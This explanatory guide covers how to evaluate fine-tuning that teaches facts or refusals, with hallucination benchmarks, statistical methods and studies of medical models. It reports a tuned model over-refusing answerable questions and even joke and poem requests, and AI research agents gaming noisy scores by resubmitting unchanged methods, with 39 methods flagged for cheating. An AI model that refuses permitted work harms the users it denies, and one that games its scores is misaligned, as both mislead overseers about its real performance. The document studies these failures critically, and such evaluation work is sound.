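WildHalu asks about 500 subjects in fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half have no Wikipedia page, so the grader looks for evidence on Google. The models know these subjects better, and refusals play a smaller part:

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported (%) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 2,460 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
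| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 2,920 | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| UNIT_cut | 0 | 8,111 | 1,880 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 1,950 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,160 | 84.2 | 84.1 |

The refusals here were less accurate. For eight of the 55 subjects that Recall Rewrite declined, at least 70% of the standard SFT model's claims were true. One was Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, and all 21 of that model's claims about it were correct. When Recall Rewrite does guess, its guesses are no more accurate than before. It wrongly gave the Pokémon Glaceon wings and a second type, and 15 of its 22 claims about Glaceon were false.

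The pattern held for a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. Recall Rewrite raised its Biography score from 35.2 to 56.6, while refusals rose from 3 to 120 and supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

A small model can decline often and still give many supported facts about the people it does write about. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen declined 243 of the biographies, about as many as Recall Rewrite did, and still made 6,100 supported claims. Alibaba used far more data and further stages of training, so we can't conclude much about Recall Rewrite itself from the comparison.

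### What makes the model decline

To isolate the effect of unknown facts, Becker and colleagues trained three more models on the same 1,777 answered prompts and the same number of refusals, 302. They varied only which of the claims that need knowledge stayed in the answers. These are the Biography results, with the last column calculated as above:

| Known claims in training (%) | Refusals | Supported claims | Supported (%) | FActScore | FActScore without refusals |
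|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8 | 69.9 | 47 |
| 50 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 37 |
| 0 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 38 |

The three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but one declined 214 times and the others hardly at all. A likely reason is that when the training answers contain only facts the model already knows, it can learn to decline whenever it doesn't know the answer. If the training answers also include facts it doesn't know, not knowing the answer no longer predicts a refusal. This fits the behaviour-cloning argument that a model copies how its training examples treat unfamiliar questions.

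The models trained on 50% and 0% known claims scored almost the same, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with the share of known facts. WildHalu shows the same pattern, with 84.7% of claims supported in the 100% setting and about 79% in the other two. Training answers were also longer in the 100% setting, at 16.5 claims against 12.6 in the 0% setting, and the researchers did not control for length. They ran the experiment on one base model and one dataset.

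The number of refusals in the training data also affects FActScore. In another set of runs, the researchers kept Recall Rewrite's 3,165 answers but cut the refusals from 302 to 100. The model then declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7. About 200 short refusals therefore account for well over half of Recall Rewrite's reported gain over standard SFT. It is hard to compare two training methods by FActScore without knowing how many refusals each dataset contains.

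### Whether the refusals fall on the right questions

Becker and colleagues also tested refusals directly with UnknownBench, which mixes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in its FalseQA part rest on a false premise. Those in the NEC part ask about invented concepts, and those in the RefuNQ part are real search questions with a noun replaced by an invented word.

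Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines. Precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. With recall *R*, precision *P* and equal numbers of both kinds of question, the model also declines a share *R*(1 − *P*)/*P* of the answerable ones. Each cell gives the percentage for standard SFT, then for Recall Rewrite:

| Question set | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions declined |
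|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6 → 64.1 | 83.1 → 74.0 | 12 → 23 |
| NEC | 43.9 → 66.3 | 79.0 → 71.4 | 12 → 27 |
| RefuNQ | 50.7 → 79.1 | 67.7 → 62.6 | 24 → 47 |

The paper stresses that Recall Rewrite has the best F1 score, an average of precision and recall, on all three sets. But on RefuNQ it declines nearly half of the questions that have an answer. The share of questions it handles correctly, by answering or declining as it should, rises only from 63.3% to 65.9% on RefuNQ and falls from 72.6% to 70.8% on FalseQA. Most of the change comes from declining more often, with little improvement in telling which questions to decline.

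That verdict may be somewhat harsh, because UnknownBench counts a question as answerable if it has an answer, even if that answer is missing from the knowledge of a model with 4 billion parameters. Some of the refusals counted as false may therefore be cases where the model lacked the answer. The Biography test is closer to what the pump company needs because it shows what another version of the model would have said about the same person.

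Recall Rewrite also refused some requests that didn't call for facts. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative tasks, and gave "insufficient information" as the reason. The 302 refusals in its training data included replies to requests for a joke and for a drawing of a cat in a hat. The two models did equally well on the prompts without refusals.

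### When more refusal is the fix

More refusal is the intended fix only when the target is fabrication, and only for pumps whose ratings the assistant lacks. The pump company can check where the refusals fall by sorting them by what the untuned assistant did with each question. Suppose the tuned assistant declines for 110 of the 160 pumps whose ratings it used to invent, and for 30 of the 240 it used to get right, and answers the rest as before. If a right rating is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs *c*, the change in its score is

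$$110\,c-30$$

The trade is worthwhile if *c* is more than about 0.27. The company should accept the trade, because an invented pressure limit can cause a pipe to burst. For an assistant that suggests paint colours, the trade could easily not be worthwhile.

If the company had instead wanted to teach the assistant the missing ratings, the same tuning would have failed. The assistant now gives 210 right ratings, down from 240, even though its error rate has fallen from 40% to 12.5%.

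## How should the before-and-after comparison be designed and analysed?

Fine-tuning can reduce the number of right ratings the assistant gives as well as the number of wrong ones, so the pump company should decide what would count as success before training. The procedure below is for the company's hardest aim, teaching the assistant the 130 or so pressure ratings it lacks.

### Decisions to make before training

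The target failure is that the assistant does not give the right pressure rating for pumps whose ratings it doesn't know. The main score is the percentage of taught ratings it gives correctly when asked in new wordings, with wrong answers and refusals counted separately. The company also has to choose the smallest useful change, meaning the smallest gain that would justify the cost of training and maintaining its own model, perhaps 30 percentage points. It should also limit harm, such as by allowing a loss of no more than 5 percentage points on ratings the assistant already knew.

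If the company makes these choices after it has the results, it will be tempted to emphasise whichever score went up. With five independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The size of the change also determines how many questions the company needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for comparing models *A* and *B* on the same questions:

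$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two models' true success rates varies from question to question. Each σ² measures how much a model's score on a single question varies when the evaluator repeats the question, and each *K* is the number of times the evaluator asks that model each question. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9, the answers have no randomness, and detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions.

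A few dozen questions are enough to detect a gain of 30 points, but small losses require many more. If tuning changes the result on about 12% of the known ratings, the company needs roughly 380 questions to detect a loss of 5 points and about 2,400 to detect a loss of 2. It has only 240 known ratings, so it would have to add other figures from the data sheets, such as flow rates.

Evaluators can also ask each question several times. With 198 questions, Miller calculates that asking ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each additional repeat helps less, because repeated answers to one question provide no information about other questions. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance of its score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than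 two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to save compute, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. This setting removes the randomness by making the model always give its most probable answer. A model that is right 51% of the time on a question would then score 1, and one that is right 49% of the time would score 0, so a tiny difference between two models could look like a complete change.

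### Five sets of questions

The company teaches 100 of the missing ratings and holds back the other 30 or so until the test is over. It mixes 40 known ratings into the training data, because training only on unknown facts does more damage. It then tests the assistant on five sets of questions:

| Question set | Contents | Result if the fix worked |
|---|---|---|
| Taught ratings, reworded | The 100 taught ratings, in wordings absent from the training data | At least 30 points more right answers |
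| Missing ratings, not taught | The 30 that the company held back | About as many right answers as before, and no more invented figures |
| Ratings known before | 100 that the untuned assistant gave reliably, none of them in the training data | A loss within the agreed limit |
| Unanswerable questions | 50 about pumps that do not exist, such as the T-45 | At least as many refusals as before |
| Ordinary tasks | 100 typical jobs, such as converting units or replying to a complaint | The same quality as before |

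The reworded questions can include the yes/no questions, comparisons and longer tasks that test whether the assistant can use a rating, not just repeat it.

The company can use the ratings it held back from training to check its other results. If the assistant starts getting many of them right after training, it can't have learned them from the training examples in the ordinary way. It may have become better at guessing common ratings, or worked out a rule that links ratings to model numbers. The company may also have mistaken some recall failures for missing knowledge, or accidentally included the answers in the training data. If the assistant used to decline these questions and now invents figures, the training has taught it to guess.

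A company that wanted to stop fabrication would train the assistant to decline questions about the 100 pumps' ratings instead of teaching it the ratings. The 30 pumps left out of training would then become the main test, because an assistant that declines only for the pumps in its training data has memorised which pumps to decline.

### What to compare the tuned assistant with

The company should put the same questions to four other versions of the assistant. Suppose it gets these percentages of right answers:

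| Version | Taught ratings, reworded | Ratings known before |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, same prompt | 12 | 94 |
| Untuned, with example answers in the prompt | 16 | 96 |
| Tuned only on known ratings | 18 | 97 |
| Tuned on the missing ratings | 61 | 88 |
| Untuned, with the data sheet in the prompt | 98 | 99 |

The tuned and untuned assistants get the same prompt and differ only in training, so the 49-point gain must come from training or chance. But part of the gain may come from the form of the answers. Adding a few solved examples to the untuned assistant's prompt produces 4 of the 49 points.

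The version tuned only on known ratings is a format control. It trains on the same number of examples, in the same wordings and for the same number of steps, but 100 other known ratings replace the missing ones, so it gets the same practice in answering without seeing a missing rating. The tuned assistant scores 43 points higher than the control, which is a better estimate than 49 points of how much it learned from the missing ratings. The control also isolates the damage done by training on the missing ratings. On ratings known before, the tuned assistant scores 9 points lower than the control, but only 6 points lower than the untuned assistant. Kaplan and colleagues used the same kind of control in their work on forgetting.

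The company can check its questions by putting the data sheet in the untuned assistant's prompt. If the assistant still got many of them wrong, the company would suspect its grader or the wording of the questions. In this example, the untuned assistant with the data sheet also scores 37 points higher than the fine-tuned assistant.

A benefit of tuning can also disappear when the prompt supplies the facts. *MedMeta* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with MedGemma, a version specialised for medicine, on writing the conclusions of medical reviews that combine many studies. When the prompt included retrieved source material, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference between the two. When the models worked from memory, the model judges rated MedGemma significantly higher. A company that plans to supply documents should therefore compare the tuned and untuned models with those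 documents in the prompt, since a gain that appears only without them may not matter to its customers.

### A paired analysis of 400 questions

Suppose the company runs a second trial with temperature limits, which the assistant knew less well. It asks one question about each of its 400 pumps, before and after tuning:

| | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 100 | 20 |
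| Wrong before tuning | 50 | 230 |

The score rises from 120 to 150 right answers, or from 30% to 37.5%. To find out how much of this 7.5-point gain could be chance, the company should use a paired comparison, which looks at the change on each question. Each of the 50 gains counts as +1, each of the 20 losses as −1, and the other 330 questions as 0. With *g* gains, *l* losses and *n* questions, Miller's formula for the standard error of a paired difference becomes, to a very close approximation,

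$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{70-\frac{30^2}{400}}\approx 0.0206$$

The 95% confidence interval is 7.5 ± 1.96 × 2.06 points, or about 3.5 to 11.5.

McNemar's test gives a second check, using only the questions whose result changed. If tuning had made no difference, a change would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and 70 changes should split about evenly. The test statistic is

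$$\chi^2=\frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l}=\frac{30^2}{70}\approx 12.9$$

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. With only a few changes, the company should calculate the probability directly, as for a series of coin tosses.

Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be

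$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{400}+\frac{0.375\times0.625}{400}}\approx 0.0333$$

which gives an interval of about 1 to 14 points. The paired interval is narrower because the two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same pumps, with a correlation of 0.62. To get an equally narrow interval without pairing, the company would need about 2.6 times as many questions. Miller calls the improvement "free", since it requires no extra answers, only a record of which ones were right.

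That record also shows that the assistant no longer correctly answers 20 of the 120 questions it used to get right, or one in six. If it gives a customer the wrong temperature limit for a pump, its new knowledge of other pumps doesn't help that customer. The company should read those 20 answers before deciding whether to release the new version.

### Related questions and small losses

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the company had instead asked about 100 pumps in four wordings each, it would still have 400 answers, but an assistant that learned one pump's limit would probably improve on all four of its questions. Miller recommends grouping related questions into clusters and using

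$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where *dᵢ* is the change on question *i*, *d̄* is the average change, and the inner sum covers the questions in one cluster *c*. If the four answers about a pump nearly always change together, the standard error roughly doubles. The interval then runs from slightly below zero to nearly 16 points, and the company can no longer rule out chance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error of one score, from 0.44 to 1.34.

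The formulas also treat the questions as a sample from a larger population, which makes sense if the company wants to know how the same training would work on future pumps. But if it tests every pump it sells and cares only about those pumps, the choice of pumps adds no sampling error, and the interval is somewhat too wide. The results are still subject to randomness in the answers and the training.

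Unlike the gain, the loss on known pressure ratings should be judged against the loss the company agreed to tolerate, which is 5 points. The company should accept the new version only if the whole interval for the change lies above −5. Suppose the fall from 94 to 88 right answers on 100 questions consists of 9 losses and 3 gains. The interval then runs from a loss of 12.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The loss is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero, but the data are also consistent with a loss of 12 points. The new version therefore fails the test, and the company needs more questions or a gentler training method.

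### Medical models and their own base models

Companies and researchers have released many "medical" language models, made by training a general model further on medical text. Developers often reported results for these models without testing the original general model, or compared a fine-tuned medical model with one that had not been fine-tuned.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 sets of medical questions. Most of the training was continued pre-training on research articles, not SFT, but the comparison works the same way. For each model separately, they tried 11 prompt formats with each of 10 sets of three solved examples, and used the combination that scored best on validation questions for the test questions. To get a paired confidence interval, they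 resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the two models each time.

The medical model did significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The other 49.8% were ties, meaning the interval included zero.

The researchers then repeated the analysis using a method they say is common in the field. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model and counted the higher-scoring model as the winner. With no solved examples in the prompt, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5%, even though the models themselves were unchanged.

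*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the study, shows that even a small difference in the prompt can matter. One example is Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama 2. When the prompt was chosen separately for each model, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons and lost 36.4%. When both models used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% and lost none. For one set of questions, the best prompts for the two models contained the same instructions. Apart from the solved examples, they differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". The pump company should therefore test each version of its assistant with the best prompt for that version, and also test them all with the same prompt.

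The losses also need care, because the grader marked an answer wrong if it was ambiguous or in an unexpected form. The researchers ran the test again while forcing each model to choose one of the answer letters. They also fine-tuned both models in each pair on training questions from the same datasets, except for the datasets that had too few. These are the percentages of comparisons with each result:

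| Test on medical knowledge | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three solved examples, free answer | 12.1 | 49.8 | 38.2 |
| Three solved examples, answer letters only | 11.2 | 74.1 | 14.7 |
| After fine-tuning both models | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |

Restricting the models to answer letters removed more than half of the losses, so many of the losses probably reflected badly formed answers rather than missing medical knowledge. Fine-tuning both models gave each the same practice with the format, and the medical models then led by only 1.6 points on average. On questions about clinical notes, which are closer to a doctor's work, they won 6.7% of comparisons after fine-tuning and tied in 90.7%.

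In these results, medical training made little difference to answers from memory, gave a small advantage once both models had learned the format, and made some models worse at following a prompt. A tie is weak evidence that two models are equal. Some of the same study's medical image test sets had only 25 questions, too few to distinguish two models unless they differ greatly.

Later work is more favorable to medical models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 benchmarks in *Medmarks* and report that medically tuned models generally beat their general-purpose counterparts. The six medical models they tested are newer than those in Jeong and colleagues' study. They also noticed that medically tuned models were more likely to give a right answer in the wrong format, so they wrote a grader that accepts several formats. But they chose one prompt for each benchmark rather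 than for each model, and the results for Clinical-Camel show that this can favor either the medical model or the general-purpose one.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also found relative gains over base models of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average score in its tests. Comparing a tuned model with its own base shows whether the tuning helped. A company deciding which model to use should also test newer general models, because one of them may do better without any tuning.

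### The selection trap

The company chose its 100 taught pumps because the assistant had given wrong ratings for them. When the company later compared versions, the same untuned assistant got 12 of them right. It had not improved. Some of its earlier errors were due to chance, so it did not repeat them all when tested again.

This effect can be large. Suppose a model always fails 600 of 1,000 questions and answers each of the other 400 correctly half the time. In one run, it will fail those 600 and about 200 of the others. If a developer retests the same model on those 800 or so failures, it will answer about 100 correctly. If the developer had fine-tuned the model in between and the tuning had done nothing, it would still appear to have fixed one failure in eight.

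If *pᵢ* is the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, the expected number of these false fixes is

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,p_i = 400\times 0.5\times 0.5 = 100$$

The expected number of questions that go from right to wrong is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is also 100. In a test of all 1,000 questions, these losses cancel out the false fixes on average. A developer who tests only the failures excludes every question that could get worse, so the false fixes look like improvement. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

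The simplest remedy is to run the untuned model again on the selected questions and use that score as the baseline. If the tuned model answers 180 of the 800 failed questions correctly and the untuned model answers 100 correctly on its second attempt, tuning accounts for about 80 of the fixes. The rerun matters for benchmarks such as HalluEditBench, where every unedited model starts with a score of zero.

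If the model answers at temperature 0, rerunning the untuned model can fail to show that some of the tuned model's new right answers may be luck. With the same prompt, the untuned model will usually repeat its earlier answers and score close to zero again. But even a slight change to the model's parameters can change its answer to a question on which two answers were almost equally probable. The company can vary the solved examples in the prompt between runs, as SliCK does, or compare the tuned assistant with the format control, which has also been through training.

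Another remedy is to use one set of answers to select the questions and a separate set to measure the baseline. Asking each question several times before selecting also helps. If the developer keeps only questions that the model fails ten times in a row, a question with a 50% success rate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being kept, so the selected set will contain the 600 impossible questions and probably none of the others. Questions with a 5% success rate would still be kept about 60% of the time, so the developer should still measure the baseline on new answers.

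The same problem can make a model seem to have forgotten things when it hasn't. In the run that produced 800 failures, the model also got about 200 questions right. If the developer labels those 200 "known" and asks them again, the unchanged model will fail about 100 of them, and it will appear to have forgotten half of what it knew. The pump company should ask the model about each rating several times to decide which ones it knows, then take the baseline from new answers.

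### Choosing a version without using up the test

Fine-tuning usually produces several saved versions of a model, and reporting the best test score among them exaggerates the result, as may have happened in FineTuneBench. Suppose ten versions would each get 60% of the taught ratings right in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best score on 100 questions would be about 7.5 points too high on average. In practice, the exaggeration would be somewhat smaller.

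The company should therefore set aside the questions about some pumps for development, use them to choose the model version, the learning rate and the prompt, and run the final test once on the questions about the remaining pumps. Splitting the wordings of each question between the two groups would not be enough, because a version that happens to have learned the T-40's rating will do well on every question about the T-40.

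Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a more elaborate version of this arrangement. They asked AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

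One of the ten faults was hallucination, which the researchers defined as making claims that a supplied source does not support. This is closer to contradicting a data sheet than to lacking a rating, so the study says little about whether training can add missing facts. Its design is useful all the same. For hallucination, it had these three layers of tests:

| Test | Material | Use |
|---|---|---|
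| Benchmarks to improve | RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, including versions with several turns of conversation | The agents saw their scores but never the test questions |
| Held-out benchmark | SummEdits, which tests whether summaries are consistent with their sources | The agents did not know of it; the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri audit | New conversations in which another AI model tries to provoke the fault | The final test, which played no part in choosing a method |

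Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closed 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks would score 0.4 (the cube root of 0.064), compared with 0.57 under an ordinary average. This was useful because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

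For all ten faults, the method that led on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Nobody had used the held-out scores to pick those methods, so this comparison is free of selection bias. The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose methods, which beat the untrained model in almost all of the Petri audits and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits, so any blind spot it has would affect both steps.

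The scores that the agents were trying to raise are less reliable. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues point out that such an agent score is too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. They also note that the human researchers submitted a single idea and could not test and revise it.

Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard by luck. A developer who keeps retesting an assistant until it passes is also exploiting noise, perhaps without meaning to.

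The study also shows how a loose test for side effects can miss real losses. According to the paper, scores on the instruction-following test IFEval fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for hallucination. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The methods passed because the researchers rejected one only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that with 200 prompts, a score has to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points to fail. If the two models' results were as closely correlated as the pump assistant's, a paired interval on the same 200 prompts could detect a drop of about 6 points.

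In another experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. However, the agents used Petri to guide their search, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than the audits in the main study.

### Repeating the training

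The interval of 3.5 to 11.5 points for temperature limits describes one tuned copy of the assistant. If the company trained again on the same data with the examples in a different order, it would get a different copy, which might gain more or less. Suppose it trains five copies, and they gain 7.5, 2, 9, 4 and 5 points on the same 400 questions. The average is 5.5 points and the standard deviation is 2.8. With five runs, the 95% interval for the average is

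$$5.5\pm 2.78\times\frac{2.8}{\sqrt5}\approx 5.5\pm 3.5$$

or about 2 to 9 points. This interval describes the training recipe on these questions, and it does not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The pump company will probably retrain whenever its catalogue changes, so it needs to know how much the result varies between training runs. If it planned to release one copy and never retrain, it would mainly need a good test of that copy. It should also repeat the format control, because a single control run that happened to score low would make the assistant seem to have learned more than it did. If the company wants to release the best of the five copies, it should choose using the development questions, then test that copy with questions about pumps that have not yet been used.

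### Keeping test answers out of the training data

Splitting questions at random can leave overlap between the training data and the test. If the company writes five questions about every pump and randomly sets a fifth of them aside for the test, most of the pumps in the test will also be in the training data. The test then can't show how the assistant answers questions about a pump it wasn't trained on. The company should assign each pump to a question set before writing the questions.

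The test questions also have to be worded differently from the training paraphrases. If a language model writes both, it will often produce the same sentence twice, or two that differ by a word, and removing exact duplicates leaves the near-duplicates in. Real customers' questions make a better test, provided the company collects them separately and keeps them away from whoever prepares the training data.

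Test questions from published datasets can also end up in training data. Jeong and colleagues removed some training questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images, because the same questions appeared in its official test set. They also left out Clinical-Camel's results on MedQA, a set of exam questions, because the model's developers had trained it on some of them.

Other leaks come through related facts. If the company holds back the T-60's pressure limit but trains on "The T-60 can take 6 bar more than the T-40" and on the T-40's limit of 10 bar, the assistant can add the two numbers to get the T-60's limit of 16 bar. A table for the whole T series would include that limit directly. Before training, the company should remove every training example that contains the model number of a held-back pump.
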